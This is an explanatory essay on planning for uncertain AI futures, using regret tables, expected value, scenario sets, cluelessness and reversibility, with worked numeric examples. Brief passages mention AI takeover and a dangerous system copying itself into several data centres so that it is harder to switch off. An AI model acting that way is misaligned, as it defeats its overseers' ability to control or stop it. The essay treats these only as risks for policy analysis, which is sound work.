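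A hypothetical country has three plans for dealing with automation. Plan A keeps taxes low and changes nothing. Plan B retrains office workers for manual trades. Plan C builds a public fund that buys shares in companies and pays everybody a dividend. The government scores how well people would do under each plan in three futures. The regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | Most jobs stay | Office jobs go | Nearly all jobs go | Largest regret |
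|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low taxes | 10 (0) | 4 (5) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| B: retraining | 2 (8) | 9 (0) | 1 (4) | 8 |
| C: public fund | 7 (3) | 7 (2) | 5 (0) | 3 |

The government chooses the fund because it never falls more than 3 points short of the best plan, whichever future occurs. This choice doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

But suppose there is good evidence that most jobs will stay. If that future has a probability of 80 percent and the others have 10 percent each, the expected payoff from low taxes is

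$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 8.4$$

while the fund's is 6.8 and retraining's is 2.6. By choosing the fund, the government gives up 1.6 points on average to protect itself against futures that it thinks unlikely. This may still be sensible if it has little faith in its probabilities, or if a bad result would be much harder to bear than the scores suggest.

The government can also use the table to calculate how likely a future must be to change its choice. Assuming the two futures with heavy job losses are equally likely, low taxes have a higher expected payoff than the fund only if the chance that most jobs will stay is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Ministers who cannot agree on an exact probability might still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

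Judgments about likelihood also affect which futures are in the table. Suppose a critic adds a future in which corrupt managers empty the fund, so that plan C pays 0 and the other plans pay 6. The fund's largest regret rises to 6, and the government should now choose low taxes. The result is the same whether the chance of such a theft is one in three or one in a million. To keep absurd futures from determining the choice, somebody has to judge which ones are plausible enough to include, and that judgment is a rough estimate of probability.

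The choice can also depend on plans that nobody would pick. In the original three futures, suppose there is also a plan D that pays 13 if most jobs stay and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 9, so the government rejects it. But its payoff of 13 raises the fund's largest regret to 6, while the largest regret for low taxes stays at 5. The government would switch from the fund to low taxes because of a plan it had rejected. Regret is therefore better for finding a plan's weak points than for making the final choice.

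In the disagreement between Cowen and Alexander, the method favors pausing if going ahead might end in extinction and pausing could not, because the largest possible regret then comes from going ahead. If a pause might also end in extinction, perhaps because AI would have prevented some other disaster, both choices have the same maximum regret. The planner then has to judge which disaster is more likely, although the table was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

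### What should people prepare for?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably cause a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, because the total thinking done by AI is growing over 500 times faster than the total done by people. They ask readers to imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

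They call the most important problems of such a decade grand challenges. An AI takeover is one. Others would remain even if people kept control of AI:

- New weapons could be extremely destructive. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- A leader with a loyal automated army could lock in one set of values.
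- Societies would have to decide what they owe to AI systems that might be conscious. If each copy of a system could vote, whichever copied itself fastest would win elections.
- Whoever reached the resources of space first could dominate everyone else without a war.
- AI could flood public debate with very persuasive falsehoods, and people might respond by refusing to believe good arguments as well.

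MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should not rely solely on building a trustworthy superintelligence to handle these challenges, because some will arrive before such a system does. Some solutions are also available only for a limited time. For example, two rival countries might both sign an agreement to share power while each sees an even chance of getting superintelligence first. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

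So they recommend starting now on measures that don't require predicting which challenge will come first. Governments could spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using AI, and draft laws on property in space. Developers could build AI tools that help people negotiate and judge evidence.

Some of these preparations would help in almost any future. Protective equipment stockpiles and lamps that kill germs in indoor air help against both engineered and natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if AI progress stopped. Other measures could do harm in some futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists but also help a dictator find dissidents. Giving AI systems legal freedoms might make a takeover easier, or might remove their reason to attempt one. Spreading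 out data centres makes it harder for one government to seize them all, but also makes it harder to switch off a dangerous system that has copied itself into several of them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not think superintelligence is coming soon. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they distrust any policy based on estimates of catastrophic risk. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody has predicted, with measures such as reporting AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers and defending computer networks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one failure could then affect everybody. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence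 harder to control if one did arrive.

Their advice is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's than their forecasts are. Both pairs want governments to understand AI better, and both want more than a few people to have access to it. People with very different forecasts for the next twenty years can therefore support many of the same laws, which is some evidence that those laws would be useful whichever forecast is right.

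Resilience depends on having time to recover. Suppose a hospital network takes ten days to recover from a serious cyberattack. If attacks come a hundred days apart, it spends a tenth of its time recovering. If they come every five days, it never gets back to normal. Resilience also can't help if a disaster leaves no survivors, so a planner who gives extinction a substantial probability has to work on prevention as well.

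Policy institutes have published sets of scenarios that officials can use to test plans of this kind. These sets are meant to cover very different futures, whereas *AI 2027* follows one story to two endings. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI. In one, progress reaches a plateau. Others include an arms race, successful diplomacy, or dominance by a few large companies. The same year, RAND published eight scenarios for how AI as capable as people might change the balance of power between countries.

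An official considering whether to give one national company first claim on scarce chips could test the policy against each of the Centre's futures. It might look wise in the arms race and wasteful on the plateau. In the world dominated by a few companies, it might create the problem the government feared. Five stories can't cover everything, and using a computer to generate a million futures only partly solves this, because no run will include an AI takeover if the programmer's model has no way for one to happen.

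### Do scenarios mislead the people who use them?

Imagining a future can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Although neither group was given new evidence, the people who had imagined a Carter victory afterwards thought it more likely than the other group did.

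Reading several scenarios doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that experts who worked through a range of possible futures often raised their probabilities for so many of them that the total exceeded 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error because they could find a plausible path to almost any outcome.

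Cowen thinks the bias favours pessimism. He argues on Marginal Revolution that destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might hold together, so people who keep talking about the distant future become gloomier. This may explain why some people become more worried, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who writes about cures and abundance all day could be misled towards optimism.

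Planners can guard against some of this by checking that the probabilities of rival futures add up to 100 percent, with a share kept back for futures nobody has described. This check would have caught the error in Tetlock's study. Planners who use regret can't make it because they don't assign probabilities, and vividness instead biases their choice of which futures to put in the table. They could reduce that bias by asking people who disagree about AI to supply futures separately, and by writing each one in the same few plain lines. Such short descriptions would lose some of the usefulness of scenarios, since a detailed story is more likely to reveal a situation that a law doesn't cover.

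### Could people be clueless about strategy too?

A regret table still contains forecasts, because each payoff is a prediction of how a plan would turn out in a particular future. If all of the public fund's payoffs were more than 2 points too high, the government should have chosen low taxes. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know an action's long-run effects well enough to fill in such a table.

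James Lenman made this argument in 2000, and Hilary Greaves developed it in 2016 under the name cluelessness. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which changes when they get home and perhaps which children they have. Over centuries, the effects on who is born could far outweigh the help. Greaves thought this case was fairly harmless because nobody has any reason to think the unknown effects are more likely to be bad than good, so they can be ignored. She was more worried about cases where there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

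Slowing down AI is such a case. It would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it might also let a less careful country take the lead. Suppose the policy is worth 100 points if it helps in the long run and costs 100 if it backfires. With a probability $p$ that it helps, its expected value is

$$100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

If the evidence supports any probability from 40 to 60 percent, the expected value could be anything from −20 to +20. A guaranteed short-term benefit of 5 points shifts that range to between −15 and +25, so the planner still can't tell whether the policy is better than doing nothing.

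People who set out to make AI safer may have made it arrive sooner. Marginal Revolution quotes a LessWrong comment saying that ideas about AI safety played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter would have preferred a world with none of these companies, but was quite uncertain even about that. Cowen also expected warnings of doom to give national security officials more influence over AI, and doubted that the people giving the warnings would like the results.

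The philosopher Magnus Vinding argued in 2022 that being radically uncertain about outcomes need not make us equally uncertain about strategies. A chess player at the first move cannot know the final position, but she has good reason to develop her pieces and protect her king. Likewise, someone who wants to reduce suffering over the long run could build up knowledge and encourage cooperation without knowing which problems people will face.

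Vinding's reply shows that unpredictable outcomes don't necessarily leave us clueless about strategy, but it doesn't show that anyone has found a robust strategy for a singularity. Chess players know from the results of millions of other games that protecting the king is wise, but planners have no earlier singularity to learn from. The founders of the three AI companies were also building up knowledge, and both knowledge and cooperation could serve bad ends as well as good ones.

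Keeping decisions reversible is easier to defend because it requires less knowledge of the distant future. Suppose a government is considering an irreversible step, such as launching a self-copying probe, and thinks it equally likely to be worth 100 points or −100. Going ahead now has an expected value of zero. If the government can first spend a year and 10 points finding out which value is correct, it can go ahead only if the step is worth 100, and the expected value rises to 40.

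Waiting has risks of its own when there are rivals. Say there is a chance $q$ that another country uses the year to do something that costs everyone 100 points and makes the government's own decision irrelevant. The value of waiting is then

$$50(1-q) - 100q - 10 = 40 - 150q$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below about 27 percent. This is close to what Cowen was saying about China. His case for taking the plunge depends on how likely a rival is to move first and how bad that would be, and a radical agnostic would have no answer to either question.
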